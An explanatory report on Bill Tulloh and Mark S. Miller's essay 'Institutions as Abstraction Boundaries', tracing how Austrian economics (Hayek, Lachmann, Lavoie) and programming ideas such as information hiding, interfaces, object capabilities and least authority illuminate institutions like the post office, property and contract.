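# "Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries" by Bill Tulloh and Mark S. Miller

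## The economics and programming behind the essay, before 2002

*Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries* is an essay by Bill Tulloh and Mark S. Miller about how everyday institutions, such as shops and standard contracts, help strangers make plans that fit together. It is a chapter of Jack High's *Humane Economics* (2006), a volume in memory of the economist Don Lavoie, who died in 2001. The essay addresses the Austrian school of economics, which treats the market as a process of learning and adjustment. Tulloh and Miller argue that Austrian economists have written a great deal about prices and abstract rules but have largely neglected the store fronts, contracts and particular markets that people deal with from day to day. They say software developers already call such things abstraction boundaries, meaning interfaces that hide the client's reasons from the provider and the provider's methods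 from the client. In their view, drawing and redrawing these boundaries is a part of the market process that economists have missed.

Tulloh had worked at George Mason University's School of Public Policy, where Lavoie held a chair, and had been Lavoie's co-author since 1990. Miller is a computer scientist who works on secure programming, including ways for one program to use another without fully trusting it.

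### The knowledge problem

The Austrian case against central planning started with Ludwig von Mises, who asked how anyone could allocate resources rationally without money prices. A planner with a stock of steel can build a bridge or many ploughs, and needs a common measure to choose between them. Friedrich Hayek shifted the argument to knowledge. Much of what matters to an economy consists of small, local facts that the people on the spot know and the planner doesn't, such as that a machine stands idle half the week or that a worker has a skill nobody is using.

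The short note *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness* (2025) usefully divides the argument. Nobody could gather all the relevant knowledge in one place, and even with all of it, nobody could compute the right allocation. Hayek also doubted that people can put all of it into words, a separate objection that would hold however fast the planner's computers were.

In a market, prices help people coordinate their plans. If a copper mine floods, copper becomes more expensive, and a plumber on another continent who has never heard of the mine switches to plastic pipe. Tulloh and Miller recount in a later paper, *The Coherence and Flexibility of the Institutional Order*, that Hayek had by 1937 redefined economic equilibrium as the coordination of plans, a state in which separately made plans fit together well enough for each to succeed. This definition is relevant to programming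 because programmers also have to make separately written plans fit together.

Lavoie, who had taken a degree in computer science before his doctorate in economics, revived this case in two books published in 1985. One of them, *Rivalry and Central Planning*, reopened the historical debate over socialist planning. Lavoie concluded that the market socialists, who wanted public ownership combined with some use of prices, had not answered Mises, contrary to the usual history. According to Peter Boettke, he thought that a preoccupation with static equilibrium models, which take the available resources and people's wants as given, had diverted the debate from the real question of how coordination comes about over time. Lavoie's answer was that a society discovers its resources and wants through rivalry among firms. Israel Kirzner, who supervised Lavoie's thesis, went further in High's volume,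 arguing that without market prices a planner cannot even state the allocation problem, let alone solve it.

The other book, *National Economic Planning: What Is Left?*, applied the argument to the industrial policies of the day. Lavoie called the complexity of a modern economy a reason for relying on "the social intelligence generated by market forces" (reprinted in DBx 2019, *Quotation of the Day*). Advocates of these policies often said that this complexity made planning necessary. According to the economics website Econlib, the phrase "knowledge problem" comes from this book, not from Hayek.

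The argument is stronger against full central planning than against lesser interventions. Firms routinely license designs and software to one another, so some economic knowledge is easy to transfer. One can also accept Hayek's view of the market as an information processor without accepting his politics. According to a Santa Fe Institute account of recent work on Hayek, that view does not necessarily lead to laissez-faire. *Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries* relies mainly on the modest part of the argument, that knowledge is dispersed and people must nevertheless coordinate.

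### Lachmann's problem

Prices reflect scarcity, but they don't give a traveller grounds for expecting a train to come. Ludwig Lachmann (1906–1990) studied expectations of this kind. He took his doctorate in Berlin, emigrated to England in 1933, came under Hayek's influence at the London School of Economics, and much later taught Lavoie. He insisted that nobody can know today what they will learn tomorrow, so people's expectations will differ and some of their plans will fail. Critics took this to mean that rational planning was impossible and called him a nihilist. In *Institutions as Knowledge Capital*, Foss and Garzarelli (2006) reply that the critics overlooked his theory that institutions steady people's expectations of one another.

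Lachmann gave an early version of that theory in a 1950 lecture, which Tulloh and Miller quote. A person who turns on the radio or waits for a train assumes that the purposes that moved other people yesterday will still move them today. Lachmann distinguished this expectation from the expectation that the moon will rise, because a general strike could upset the first but not the second. By 1970, in *The Legacy of Max Weber*, he was describing an institution as "a common signpost" by which large numbers of people orient their plans. They can then depend on thousands of strangers without knowing anything about those strangers' purposes.

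The economist Richard Langlois, in *Orders and Organizations*, uses a simple game to show how an institution reduces what people need to know in this way. Two drivers approach each other, and each must choose a side of the road. If both keep right, each gets a payoff of 2; if both keep left, each gets 0; if they choose differently, each gets −10. Once everyone keeps right, no driver gains by switching alone, and no driver needs to learn the habits of the next one. The same is true once everyone keeps left, although the payoffs are lower. A convention can therefore be stable and useful even when a better one exists, and it is hard to change because everybody has to switch together, as drivers did when Sweden changed sides.

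Lachmann saw that institutions help people plan because they are stable, but that an institution that never changed would eventually stop being useful as the world changed. He asked how an economy reconciles the need for coherence with the need for flexibility, and his main answer was to separate two kinds of institution. Fundamental institutions are the rules of property and contract, which he thought "almost immutable". Secondary institutions grow up within those rules as people trade and experiment, and they can change often. Examples include post offices and standard contracts, to which Foss and Garzarelli add the firm, the stock exchange and the wheat market. Secondary institutions can change safely because the rules of property and contract stay fixed. Lachmann added that people can widen an existing institution to serve new interests without upsetting the plans already built on it,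 and that a society must forbid changes that threaten the whole order.

Lachmann's distinction between fundamental and secondary institutions is not entirely firm. He first called the two kinds external and internal, and later fundamental and secondary. Langlois observes that the terms are relative, since a constitution that establishes property rights is itself internal to the institution of language, and the common law of contract is internal to property. *Lachmann on Fundamental and Secondary Institutions* (Liberty Matters, 2018), by one of the essay's two authors, concedes that Lachmann's meaning is "obscure". The theory also has a larger gap at its center. Lachmann explained which institutions must stay fixed and which may change, but he only hinted at how a secondary institution can keep changing while people continue to plan around it. Tulloh and Miller looked to programming for the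 missing mechanism.

### Objects, interfaces and watches

An address book in a small office program is an example of an object, which is data (here, names and telephone numbers) together with the code that works on it. The address book's interface is two requests, one to add a person and one to look up a person's number, and a promise about what each request does. Encapsulation means that other parts of the program, such as the part that prints invoices, can reach the names and numbers only by making these requests. Information hiding is the practice of concealing from the rest of the program how the address book works, such as whether it stores names alphabetically or in order of arrival.

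Suppose the program had neither protection. The programmer who writes the invoice code notices that the list is alphabetical and searches it like a dictionary, starting in the middle and moving forward or back. A colleague then starts adding new customers at the end of the list to save time. Each piece of code works when its author tests it, but when they run together, searches miss some customers who are on the list. With the interface in place, the colleague can reorder the list without anyone having to rewrite the invoice code, as long as look-ups still return the right number.

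Tulloh and Miller trace information hiding to a 1972 article by the computer scientist David Parnas on how to divide systems into modules. They also point out that economists usually treat hidden information as a hazard, such as when only the seller of a used car knows about a fault. Programmers value it because code cannot come to depend on a detail that its author never saw.

Modularity is the more general idea of dividing a system into parts that interact little with one another and much within themselves. Economists know it chiefly from Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. When either is interrupted, his unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch piece by piece, while Hora first makes small stable units and then joins them. If a watch has 1,000 parts, Hora's units have ten each, and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of an interruption each time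 either man adds a part, Tempus completes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99 to the power of 1,000). Hora completes a ten-part unit about nine times in ten (0.99 to the power of 10). He needs 111 such assemblies for every watch (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

The parable is about a single product whose design never changes, and Hora's units need to fit only Hora's watch. Tulloh and Miller report that programmers who broke large programs into modules this way got some relief from complexity, but found the modules hard to combine with others and hard to adapt when requirements changed. Objects did not fully solve these problems. In *Component-Oriented Software Technology*, Nierstrasz and Dami complained that object-oriented methods still assumed closed and stable requirements, when real systems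 had to be open and keep evolving. Lachmann made a similar complaint about institutions.

### How the two fields met

The first substantial borrowing went from economics to computing. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed that software should allocate a computer's resources by buying and selling them. Miller was then at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, and K. Eric Drexler was at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. They called their approach "agoric", from *agora*, the Greek word for marketplace. They also wrote two companion papers. One gives algorithms for auctioning processor time and renting out storage, and the other compares markets with biological ecosystems. Agoric, the software venture where Miller later became chief scientist, still lists both companion papers among its foundations.

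*Markets and Computation* briefly recounts the history of programming in economic terms. It compares the first programs to Robinson Crusoe alone on his island, with few coordination problems. Larger programs resembled bureaucracies, and bugs appeared when one part changed shared data that another part relied on. Object-oriented programming addressed this by giving each object control over its own data, which Miller and Drexler likened to property rights. But processor time and memory were still allocated centrally. For example, a round-robin scheduler gives every running process an equal turn, so a process that starts ten copies of itself gets ten extra turns at the expense of other processes, much as a herdsman gains by putting more cattle on a common pasture.

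In the agoric alternative, objects pay rent for memory and bid for processor time. Prices would then settle technical questions, such as whether a program should store a result or recompute it whenever someone wants it. Storing is worthwhile when the rent is less than the rate of requests multiplied by the cost of each recomputation. If five requests arrive every hour and each recomputation costs 2 units, storing is worthwhile while the rent is below 10 units an hour. When other programs need the memory more, the rent rises above 10 and the program discards the stored copy, without a central scheduler having to compare the two uses.

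Miller and Drexler discussed several limits to the parallel. A specialized object can be copied almost instantly, whereas a human specialist takes years to train. A computer system can make a rule impossible to break, while a legal system can only punish people who break it. Trading also has costs, so, following Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist, they expected small objects to be grouped under central management, with trade only between groups, as "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Their evidence came from laboratory auctions, in which people with very little information quickly reached the prices that economic theory considers optimal, and from some similar trials with simple software traders. They admitted that no programming language for open systems yet let objects own and trade basic resources as their scheme required. In 1988 the agoric system was a design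 with some encouraging results, but nobody had shown that it would work at scale.

Lavoie's group at George Mason took up the idea from the economists' side. In 1990 Lavoie, Howard Baetjer and Tulloh published "High-Tech Hayekians" in the journal *Market Process*, with a companion note by Lavoie on the origins of an "Agorics Project". The article's subtitle offers "research topics in the economics of computation", which treats computing as a subject for economists. According to the bibliography Tulloh compiled for High's volume, the three went on in 1991 to compare object-oriented programming with the economists' critique of central planning, as responses to complexity, in an article for programmers and a paper for a conference in Bratislava. Another paper that year considered software reuse from an economist's point of view.

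Langlois joined them in 1993 for *Component Software*, a report for the consulting firm Patricia Seybold Group that took "a market perspective" on how software development was about to change. Langlois had paid attention to Lachmann's theory of institutions, and Foss and Garzarelli know of no other scholar in the new institutional economics, the modern field that analyzes institutions with economic tools, who had done so. Lavoie went on to edit a collection of Lachmann's essays, which came out in 1994. Until Lavoie's colleagues and former students held a conference in his memory, the exchange between the two fields had mostly applied economic ideas to computing. Tulloh and Miller did the reverse at the conference, using the programmer's interface to explain Lachmann's secondary institutions.

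## The essay's argument about the division of knowledge, 2002 to 2006

### From draft to chapter

Tulloh and Miller had a draft of the essay by 2002, and Miller cited it in technical work well before it was published. *Concurrency Among Strangers* (2005), a paper by Miller, Tribble and Shapiro on programming networks of computers whose owners don't trust one another, lists it as a 2002 chapter in *Social Learning: Essays in Honor of Don Lavoie*, evidently an early title for High's volume. In June 2005 a blogger reproduced a draft of that paper's introduction in Financial Cryptography's *Miller & Shapiro on Hayek's market* (2005). The draft cites the essay, as "Tulloh02", for the claim that in both programs and markets one agent will hand tasks to others "often in great ignorance of how each subtask will be carried out".

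High's volume came out on 27 October 2006 under its present title, with Tulloh and Miller's essay on pages 89 to 118. In their foreword to the 2017 reissue, Solomon Stein and Stefanie Haeffele-Balch observe that High saw social learning as the central theme of Lavoie's work, while Tulloh and Miller thought it was the knowledge problem. Stein and Haeffele-Balch also think that, after a decade of change, application program interfaces might be a better example than object-oriented design. These interfaces are published lists of the requests that one company's software can make to another's. They suit the argument well because they connect separate firms, whereas the objects in a program often belong to a single owner.

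Both authors later went over the same ground in other texts, and several of the examples below come from those.

### What prices and rules leave out

A woman who wants to post a letter owns the envelope under property law, and contract law gives her a claim on a carrier who takes her money. She knows what the service will cost from the price of a stamp. But she still doesn't know where to leave the letter or how to address it, and the carrier doesn't know what she expects to happen to it. Someone has to settle these matters before the two can deal with each other, and settling them the same way for everybody saves a great deal of trouble.

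In the essay's abstract, Tulloh and Miller write that the everyday institutions Lachmann called secondary "categorize knowledge into productive divisions" and coordinate plans through time.

Tulloh explains how knowledge is sorted in Liberty Matters' *Some Final Thoughts on Secondary Institutions* (2018). The interface divides knowledge between customers, who specify what they want, and the provider, who works out how to do it. It also defines a type of thing, so that people know when their expectations apply. A visitor to a strange town can recognize a post box, whatever its shape or age, and expect the same from it as from the one at home. The placement of the division matters because, if senders had to choose the route, each would need to learn the railway timetable, and the postal staff's knowledge of routes would be wasted.

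Coordination through time matters because people learn and change their methods while a plan is under way. A charity that prints 10,000 addressed envelopes for next year's appeal relies on the carrier to keep accepting addresses in that form, but not to keep the same vans.

In Miller's usage, an abstraction boundary is the interface, and a carrier's vans, sorting machines and staff all lie behind it. James Risser, who reviewed High's volume in 2020, instead described the boundary as a separately written subroutine that performs a function and returns a value, "a hidden portable knowledge repository", which describes the provider. The distinction matters for economics because rival carriers are separate businesses that can share the same boundary.

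### Why, what and how at the post office

Lachmann had already noticed how little a person needs to know to post a letter. He remarks that we know the Post Office works to a general plan, but that only a few aspects of it concern us, perhaps the times of collection and delivery. Tulloh and Miller quote this passage and think he came "tantalizingly close" to the programmer's idea of information hiding.

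In the doctoral thesis *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) describes the same arrangement as a client's "why", a provider's "how", and an interface between them that is the "what". With mail, for example, a sender may be paying a bill or proposing marriage, and the carrier may use a van, a train or a plane. The two sides share only the understanding that a stamped envelope will go to the address on the front.

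Programmers call it reuse when one service meets many purposes, and polymorphism when many providers offer the same service by different methods. Miller's example is a stack, which works like a pile of plates: "push" puts an item on top and "pop" takes the top item off. A calculator program that receives "3 4 + 5 ×" pushes 3 and 4, pops both when it reaches the plus sign, and pushes their sum, 7. It then pushes 5, pops both numbers at the multiplication sign, and gets 35. Another program can use the same stack to check brackets, pushing each opening bracket and popping one whenever a closing bracket arrives. The stack's interface is not specific to arithmetic or brackets. The stack may keep its items in a row of numbered slots or in a chain where each item points to the next, and both programs will work either way.

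Miller also describes two ways to spoil an interface. One is to tailor it to a single client's needs, which prevents others from reusing it. A post office that accepted only birthday cards would have this fault. The other is to expose the provider's methods, which prevents other providers from taking over the work. This would happen if senders had to write the mail train's departure time on the envelope. A new timetable would then invalidate letters already written, and an airline could not compete for the business.

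Miller concedes that polymorphism would be a fairly minor convenience if providers of the same service differed only in efficiency. It becomes more valuable when a request involves a third party. In one of his examples, Alice asks Bob, an object in a program, to print himself to an output stream that she has chosen. Bob treats every stream the same way, and where this one leads matters only to Alice. Similarly, a mail carrier puts every envelope through a letterbox the same way, and only the sender cares whether it belongs to her mother or the tax office.

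The post office example works better as an illustration of the idea than as evidence for the economics. Many states ran their postal service as a monopoly, so the move from horses to trains and planes mostly shows one provider changing its own methods. Parcel carriers, which compete to deliver addressed boxes, are closer to the market process Tulloh and Miller have in mind.

### Claire and Paul

In the 2018 Liberty Matters discussion, Tulloh gives an example of what people would lose without an interface. Claire wants to send her mother a birthday card and can't deliver it herself. Paul specializes in delivering birthday cards from Claire to Claire's mother. If they meet, their plans fit perfectly. But the plans no longer fit if Claire wants to send a card to her sister instead, or if Paul delivers only to Alice's mother. Tulloh calls the relation brittle because a slight change on either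 side ruins both plans.

The ordinary interface for posting a letter replaces Claire with any sender, the birthday card with any envelope, and her mother's house with any address. This lets Claire write to her sister and Paul find other customers. People can also use the interface for plans that nobody had thought of when the post office opened.

In an example invented for this report, 50 senders each want to be able to use any of 4 carriers. If every pair needs its own arrangement, that takes 50 × 4 = 200 arrangements. With a common interface, each sender and each carrier needs only one arrangement, to fit the interface, for a total of 50 + 4 = 54. A fifth carrier would require 50 more arrangements without the interface and one more with it.

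The saving depends on senders wanting a choice of carriers. If each sender is content to stay with one carrier, 50 private arrangements are enough, slightly fewer than the 54 fits. The count also treats every arrangement as equally difficult, but designing a service for strangers is usually harder than agreeing terms with one familiar customer. A hospital that regularly sends blood samples to one laboratory may do better with its own regular carrier, like Paul.

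More abstraction is not always better. *Rules of Abstraction* (2008), a paper on Hayek's theory of rules, places rules on a scale from those for particular people in narrow circumstances to those for everyone in all circumstances. Rules at both extremes give people little useful guidance, so the rules that help them coordinate must lie in between. Paul's service is close to the specific extreme. A carrier who promised only to "do something helpful with your envelope" would be close to the general extreme, and senders could not plan around that promise.

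Tulloh describes the same trade-off in Liberty Matters in terms of possible worlds, the ways things might turn out. To coordinate, people must partly agree on which world they are in, and knowing more about one another's actions makes this easier. But a plan that relies on very detailed knowledge works in fewer worlds. A man who knows that his parcel is on the 6:10 train can arrange for a friend to meet it at the station. If the carrier switches to a van, the parcel won't be there, but anyone relying only on delivery by Friday is unaffected.

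### How entrepreneurs redraw a boundary

As long as the interface stays the same, senders can find new reasons to write and carriers can buy new vehicles without upsetting each other's plans. Lachmann compared the institutional order to an array of fixed hinges on which institutions can move within limits. Tulloh and Miller say that abstraction boundaries serve as the hinges.

This is a little awkward, because Tulloh and Miller also say that secondary institutions *are* abstraction boundaries, and Lachmann thought that secondary institutions changed often. Secondary institutions then seem to be both the part that changes and the part that stays fixed. The two claims are compatible if they refer to different spans of time. A carrier can replace its vans overnight, while the form of an address has to last at least as long as the plans that rely on it, though somebody may eventually introduce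 a better one. Tulloh agreed in 2018 that the essay's account of Lachmann needed further clarification, and distinguishing these spans of time would be a good place to start.

Tulloh and Miller think economists have neglected the part of the market process that introduces new interfaces. In Liberty Matters, Tulloh calls their introduction "an endogenous part of the interplay between entrepreneurs and their customers", meaning that economists should explain how these interfaces arise rather than take them as given.

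If a carrier charges by weight, people who sell second-hand goods from home need a scale and a table of rates before they can quote a buyer the cost of delivery. An entrepreneur offers them a standard box instead, at one price for whatever fits inside. The sellers no longer have to know what a parcel weighs, but the carrier now has to estimate the average weight of a box. The entrepreneur has moved knowledge, and the risk that goes with it, across the boundary from the sellers to the carrier. The entrepreneur had to guess how much people would pay to stop weighing things, because existing prices for weighed parcels didn't include that information, and will learn from the profit or loss whether the guess was right.

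The economist Peter Lewin, replying to Tulloh in Liberty Matters' *Tulloh on Expectations and Institutions* (2018), found the story of Claire helpful and thought the discussion would benefit from many more examples. The request is fair because, although invented cases like the flat-price box clarify what redrawing a boundary means, only histories of actual services could show how often entrepreneurs improve on the old boundary and how often they make it worse.

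### When hidden information does harm

The flat-price box is also open to adverse selection, the economists' traditional worry about hidden information. Suppose half of the boxes are light and cost the carrier 4 to deliver, and half are heavy and cost 8. The senders know the weight but the carrier doesn't, so it charges everyone 6, which just covers the average cost. A rival who weighs parcels then offers to take the light ones for 5. Their senders switch, and the first carrier keeps only the heavy boxes, losing 2 on each. If it raises its price to 8, it has given up on one price for everyone.

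Whether the economists are right to worry about hidden information or the programmers are right to welcome it depends on which information is hidden. A sender can safely ignore the sorting method if every method gets the letter to the same address in the promised time. The weight of a box matters to the carrier because it changes what the carrier has agreed to do. A used-car seller may do no harm by leaving out the name of their mechanic, but a seller who hides a failing gearbox is hiding part of the "what", because the fault is in the car being sold. One remedy is to write the relevant fact into the interface, as a carrier does by setting a weight limit, and leave everything else hidden.

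A detail hidden from one person may still be essential to another. In a footnote, Tulloh and Miller draw on the computer scientists Colburn and Shute, who distinguish information neglect, which they associate with mathematics, from information hiding, which they associate with computing. Programmers hide details that are inessential for one purpose but keep them for purposes where they are essential. For example, a clerk tracing a lost letter needs to know which van took it, even though the sender doesn't.

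People, unlike sorting routines, may gain by breaking a promise that the other side can't easily check. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that even in software, a provider that misbehaves can often stop its client from working properly. They propose a standard called defensive consistency, under which no client can corrupt a provider or make it give incorrect service to its well-behaved clients. A carrier would meet this standard if one customer's leaking parcel could never spoil another customer's letters. The standard protects customers from one another, but not from a careless or dishonest carrier. Miller adds that most specifications of what a program should do are informal, and many are unwritten. Postal customers, similarly, may not know whether "delivery" includes leaving a parcel on a wet doorstep.

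An interface therefore lets people rely on a stranger, but it doesn't give the stranger a reason to be reliable. That reason has to come from contract law, inspection, reputation and the threat of losing customers. Miller and Tulloh later took up this problem directly in *The Elements of Decision Alignment* (2017), where they begin by asking why anyone who makes a request should expect the other party's behavior to satisfy it.

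Hidden details can also affect the client when everyone is honest. *It's Abstractions All the Way Down…* quotes the programmer Joel Spolsky's rule that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." If the sorting staff go on strike, Claire has to care how her card travels, but she can telephone her mother or take the card herself. In the draft that Financial Cryptography reproduced, Miller and Shapiro contrast people with programs. A person carrying out a plan can work out what to do when something unexpected happens, so the plan needn't cover every contingency, whereas a program has to contain instructions for all the relevant ones in advance. Everyday institutions can therefore work with much vaguer promises than software interfaces can, which is one reason not to take the comparison too far.

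The provider's ignorance of the client's reasons also has a drawback. In early 2025, according to a16z's *Call the Plumber, We've Got a Leaky Abstraction*, the US Treasury wanted the government to stop writing paper checks because each one cost $2 to process. The Treasury can measure its own costs much more easily than it can find out what recipients do with checks and how many of them would struggle with the alternative, since checks work without anyone telling the Treasury these things. Getting rid of checks may still be the right decision, but the $2 figure covers only the Treasury's costs, not the effects on recipients.

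### When the boundary is in the wrong place

A common interface makes it easy to change what lies on either side, but the interface itself becomes hard to change. In the earlier count, a sender and a carrier with a private arrangement could revise it between themselves, whereas a change to the common interface would affect all 54. Like drivers who have all settled on the worse side of the road, no one gains by switching alone. If the original designers drew the boundary badly, perhaps by requiring information that nobody now uses, people may therefore keep working around it for years.

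Langlois (2023) gives the best reason for accepting this risk. He argues that the real strength of a modular design is in innovation, which comes from recombining knowledge, whether or not the design is the best response to a given set of circumstances. People can join existing services in new ways without rebuilding each one. This helps most when the services already divide the work sensibly. If two pieces of knowledge belong together but a standard interface keeps them in separate firms, both firms may miss the improvement that would come from combining them.

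Entrepreneurs can often avoid the problem by offering a new interface beside the old one. The flat-price box needs no general agreement, because customers can still weigh their parcels if they prefer, and the carrier can withdraw the box if it fails. A new address format is harder to introduce because it has little value until both senders and carriers use it. Tulloh and Miller's account of redrawing as a market process works best for services like the box. When everyone must change an interface together, an entrepreneur with a better design also needs a way to get the others to switch.

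## Extending the argument to authority and law, 2005 to 2018

A carrier can't promise to deliver letters if anyone may take its vans. The interface defines what the carrier will do for its customers, but the carrier also needs control over its vehicles and sorting rooms to plan its rounds. Tulloh and Miller were already thinking about this kind of control in the 2006 essay. In their foreword to the reissue of High's volume, Stein and Haeffele-Balch credit Tulloh and Miller with observing that complex programs come to resemble a system of property rights and dealings governed by law rather than a centrally directed plan.

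Tulloh and Miller developed the comparison in other texts, some of them published before the essay. In his thesis, Miller credits different sources for its two parts. His account of encapsulation draws partly on Hayek's explanation of how property keeps people's plans apart, and his account of abstraction boundaries draws partly on Lachmann, by way of the essay.

### Property as encapsulation

Ownership saves people from having to reconcile a huge number of plans for the same resources. A baker who owns an oven can plan to light it at four in the morning without asking what anyone else means to do with it. If the whole street could use the oven, she would have to learn her neighbors' plans first, and a change in any of them could spoil the bread. In the draft that Financial Cryptography reproduced, Miller and Shapiro compare ownership to the way an object's code can rely on its private data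 because no other code is changing the data in the meantime. In a footnote to *Concurrency Among Strangers*, Miller, Tribble and Shapiro (2005) add that trade then brings the separated plans into cooperation, and they refer readers to the essay's draft for more.

An example in the same paper shows that exclusive control doesn't prevent every collision. A program that manages a bank account announces each new balance to two subscribers, a trading program that acts when the balance gets low and a spreadsheet that displays it. Suppose a withdrawal takes the balance to 80. The trading program receives the announcement first and deposits 50, and the manager immediately announces the new balance, 130, to both subscribers. The manager then finishes its first round of announcements by sending 80 to the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet now shows 80 while the account holds 130, although no program has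 directly accessed another's data.

The problem arose because the trading program acted in the middle of the manager's plan. In E, the programming language the paper describes, the manager can put each announcement on a to-do list, where it waits until the current task is over. The spreadsheet then receives 80 before 130. Property rights don't prevent similar problems for owners of physical things. A firm with undisputed title to its warehouse can still ship goods to an old address if two letters from a customer arrive in the wrong order. It avoids this by checking the dates on the letters.

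Miller and Shapiro conceded in 2005 that people, unlike programs, can improvise. The draft explains that, among humans, whoever carries out a plan is about as intelligent as whoever made it. The published version keeps the concession but omits this explanation. A bakery's lease, for example, can run to two pages and needn't cover what happens if a burst water main closes the street for a month, because the landlord and the baker can talk about it then. A programmer has to plan for such cases beforehand, and there are more of them when the program runs on several machines or deals with dishonest ones. Encapsulation is therefore worth even more to programmers than property is to bakers, because each kind of outside interference it rules out is one less case to program for.

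### Least authority

An interface limits what each side has to know, and *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) applies the same idea to what each side can do. Parnas's information hiding in effect gives information only to those who need to know it. The principle of least authority adds that whoever carries out a request should receive only the authority the request needs, on a "need to do" basis.

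Their first example is a game of solitaire. It needs to draw in its own window, receive the player's clicks and save a score in one file. On the ordinary desktop systems of the time, it ran with all the player's authority, so a corrupted copy could read the player's email or delete every document.

The authority that a program needs depends on how people tell it what to work on. The Unix commands *cp* and *cat* can both copy a file. *cp* receives the names of the files as text, so it must be able to open any file that the user might name. Even its least authority therefore covers the user's whole file system. With *cat*, the user's command shell opens the two files and gives the command access to only those two, which is all it needs. Similarly, someone who wants a parcel delivered can give the courier a house key and a note about which shelf to look on, or hand over the parcel at the door.

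An object-capability system allows only the second way. A program can use an object only if it holds a reference to it, and that reference both identifies the object and permits its use. A program can have a reference when the system starts, get one by creating the object, receive one from its own creator when it is created, or receive one later from a program that already has it. Two groups of objects with no link between them therefore can't become connected without outside help.

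Authority includes more than permission to use a thing directly. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, gives the example of a password file that Alice may read and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has the authority to read the file for as long as she keeps sending them, even though he has no permission. A list of permissions would not show this authority.

*The Structure of Authority* cites a draft of the essay for the claim that abstraction boundaries reduce how much the two sides know about each other. Miller and colleagues extend this to trust: a client who withholds unnecessary authority has less reason to worry about the provider's intentions. This partly fills a gap in the essay's argument, since an interface by itself gives a stranger no reason to be reliable. For example, a courier who is given a parcel but no house key can't get in and empty the house,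 though the courier could still lose the parcel.

They also bring in the knowledge problem. To give every part of a system exactly the authority it needs, a central administrator would have to understand the duties of every part, and nobody understands them all. The person making a request usually knows what it requires and can pass the right authority along with it. CapDesk, an experimental desktop written in E, and Polaris, a prototype from HP Labs, were attempts to do this for ordinary users. When a Polaris user double-clicks on a spreadsheet, Excel gets access to that file and little else.

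Miller and colleagues measure the benefit as an area. Each program gets a row as tall as its chance of falling under an attacker's control, and each asset gets a column as wide as the damage its abuse would cause. Suppose a user runs four programs, each with a 5 percent chance of being taken over, and abuse of all her files would cause 1,000 units of damage. If every program can reach every file, her exposure is 4 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 200. If each program can reach only a tenth of the value, her exposure falls to 20, and halving the reach again among the modules inside each program lowers it to 10. The reductions multiply from one level to the next, here from programs to modules, and the same practice applies above these levels, among the people in an organization, and below them, among individual objects. The figures here are invented, because Miller and colleagues had no way to estimate real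 ones. They also acknowledge that something at each level still holds all the authority, as CapDesk must in order to divide up a user's authority.

References resemble property less closely than encapsulated data do. When Alice passes Bob a reference, she keeps her own, whereas if she sells him her car, she no longer has it. Programmers can build things that transfer the way a car does, but they have to write the rules for this themselves.

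### The four-part match

In their 2017 paper on Lachmann, Tulloh and Miller pair four steps in programming with four features of an economy. The bakery in the last column is an added illustration.

| Programming | Economy | In a bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition, dividing a task into subtasks | Division of labor and capital | A mill grinds the flour and a baker bakes the bread |
| Encapsulation | Private property | Only the baker decides when to use the oven |
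| Abstraction | Secondary institutions | Mill and baker rely on a standard grade of flour |
| Composition, joining the parts | Plan coordination | The flour arrives in time and suits the bread |

Tulloh and Miller think economists have neglected the third row. Without what it covers, a baker with a secure title to her oven would still struggle, because every mill might describe its flour differently. They assign the second row to Hayek, who held that abstract rules give each person a protected domain in which to use what they alone know. They assign the third to Lachmann, and they think each economist had a piece that the other lacked.

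The essay had answered Lachmann's question about stability and change with an interface that stays constant while plans change around it. The 2017 paper adds that people can widen the interface when they need something new from the interface itself, which Tulloh and Miller identify with subtyping in programming. A subtype keeps all the guarantees of the original type and adds something more, so it can replace the original without disrupting anyone who relied on it. A post office that introduces signed-for delivery widens its service in this way, because people who send ordinary letters can carry on as before. If it started returning every envelope without a postcode, the new service would not be a subtype of the old one, because letters that used to arrive would now come back.

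Subtyping is a useful addition to Lachmann because it makes his rather loose idea of widening checkable. But it covers only change by addition. A carrier that has promised its customers Saturday deliveries can't use subtyping to stop them. The test also protects only the people who use the interface. A private courier that depended on signed-for deliveries may go out of business when the post office offers them too. Tulloh and Miller accept disappointments like this, quoting Hayek's remark that "every change must disappoint some expectations".

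Tulloh and Miller here reuse Lachmann's image of the hinges, which comes from a 1979 article called "The Flow of Legislation and the Permanence of the Legal Order". The title suggests that the hinges he had in mind may have been the rules of law, with post offices and the like moving around them. On that reading, secondary institutions would no longer awkwardly be both the part that moves and the part that doesn't, but the essay would lose some of its support from Lachmann.

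Tulloh and Miller don't identify anything in programming that corresponds to Lachmann's ban on changes that threaten the whole order. The omission matters for law because someone has to decide which changes the ban covers.

### Layers and boundaries

In the 2018 Liberty Matters exchange, Tulloh answered Peter Lewin's request for clarification of the essay by distinguishing two dimensions of abstraction, layers and boundaries. A programming language is an abstraction layer that hides the physical machine, so a programmer can reason about what a program will do without thinking about voltages. Tulloh also classes property and contract as abstraction layers, since they let people reason about one another without knowing each other's particular circumstances. Someone buying a second-hand bicycle needs to know whether the seller owns it and what price they agreed on, but not why the seller needs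 the money. An abstraction boundary runs between two parties on the same layer, and Tulloh puts secondary institutions such as the post office in this category.

This distinction is why he is uncomfortable with the common description of institutions as "rules of the game". He accepts it for property and contract, but he thinks that describing the posting of letters as a game, though possible, would obscure how the interface joins people with different plans. The law of contract applies to Claire and her carrier alike, but the interface gives them different tasks, since she writes the address and the carrier finds it.

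Layers also help answer Langlois's objection that what counts as fundamental depends on where one starts. Miller notes that anyone analyzing a program has to choose a frame of reference, in which a platform enforces the rules and the programs running on it follow them. An operating system is a platform for its applications and also a program running on a machine. In the same way, contract law can be fundamental for a carrier and secondary for someone studying constitutions, without contradiction.

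Another participant, Mario Rizzo, suggested thinking in terms of hierarchies of rules. In Liberty Matters, Tulloh used this idea to explain a further difference Lachmann had noticed. The legal order has no gaps, because a more general rule applies where a specific one is missing, but the wider institutional order has many. Post offices and railways, for example, need each other's services but don't form a seamless system.

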